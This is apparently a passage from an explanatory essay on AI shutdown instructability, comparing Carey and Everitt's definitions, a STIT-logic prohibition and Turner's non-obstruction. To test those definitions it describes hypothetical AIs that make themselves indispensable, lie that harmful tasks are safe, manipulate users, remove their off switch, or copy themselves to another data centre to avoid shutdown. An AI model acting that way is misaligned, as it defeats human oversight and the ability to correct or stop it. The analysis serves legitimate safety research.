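| Ties itself to a hospital's power supply | No | No, it is not cautious |
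| Says that a harmful task is safe, so nobody stops it | No | No, the person is not vigilant |
| Keeps running after a storm has cut the line | No | No, it is not obedient |
| Removes the switch but always obeys spoken requests | Yes | Yes |

Swapping the labels also breaks one of the conditions, but which one depends on what counts as a request. If pressing the wrongly labelled switch is a request, the AI fails to obey it. If only pressing the correct switch is a request, a person who needs to stop the AI might not make one, so the person is not vigilant.

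If the storm keeps every request from reaching the AI, the AI can be obedient only by shutting itself down unasked. Under the plain prohibition on removing people's ability to stop it, the AI may keep working, since it did not cause the loss. Obedience is therefore closer to a duty to guarantee that people keep this ability than to the prohibition.

Vigilance requires even more, because an AI may fall short of it through no fault of its own. If the overseer falls asleep while a harmful task is running, the AI is not shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt say explicitly that the property belongs to the AI and a particular person jointly. They can ask the AI to ensure a request because they represent the person as a mechanism that responds to information, not as an agent with choices. In STIT logic, the AI cannot guarantee that H presses the switch if H is able to wait. The closest counterpart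 uses the rational-choice operator:

[AI]X(*danger* → [H rstit]*stop*)

The AI guarantees that if there is danger at the next moment, a rational H will stop it. This guarantee protects people from lies and missing information but not from their own inattention.

The AI that removes the switch shows the opposite difference. It could ignore a spoken request, so H no longer has a choice that guarantees *stop*, and the AI has seen to LOSS. But it never does, so it is obedient. Carey and Everitt judge the AI by its policy, meaning what it would do in each situation. The plain prohibition also protects people if the AI's policy is not what they think it is.

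Their definition also covers only shutdown. They acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result is good enough that a vigilant person would not want to stop it. A STIT rule can separately protect people's ability to correct the AI, but it needs the additional bans on influence to cover manipulation.

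### What if people changed their minds?

Carey and Everitt compare shutdown instructability with non-obstruction, an idea from Alex Turner. To test whether people are in control, we imagine that they wanted something different and acted accordingly. An AI is non-obstructive over a range of such changes if, under each of them, its behaviour would turn out at least as well for people as an immediate shutdown.

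This test can detect the loss of an ability that nobody uses. In the switch model, the AI keeps running both when H waits at a working switch and when the AI has cut the line. If H had wanted the AI to stop, H would have pressed the working switch and shut it down. An AI that has cut the line is obstructive because it would have kept running against H's wishes.

An AI can fail this test even if it always shuts down when it should. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user asks. It stops exactly when stopping is best, but it would still do the opposite of what the user asked if the user simply wanted it to obey.

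It can be proved that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person vigilant. This equivalence does not include caution, so a non-obstructive AI can make itself indispensable, for example by running a hospital's power supply. Its results only have to be at least as good as those of shutting it down, and it has made shutdown disastrous.

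The plain prohibition is easier to apply in one respect, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for people. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers could calculate this exactly, they could build an AI to pursue it directly and would have much less need for instructions. They hope that approximate methods will help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training agents to prefer reversible actions. But the equivalence holds only if the person is vigilant with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of this.

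Whether people can stop the AI depends on how *stop* is defined, though not on anybody's values. Carey and Everitt note that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, or useless if the system has handed its work to other AIs. They count an AI as shut down only if any AIs it has created have shut down too. If *stop* instead means only that the original program halts, an AI can copy itself to another data centre without disabling its off switch. H can still stop the original, so KEEP is true and the AI has obeyed the plain prohibition, even though its copy carries on with the task.
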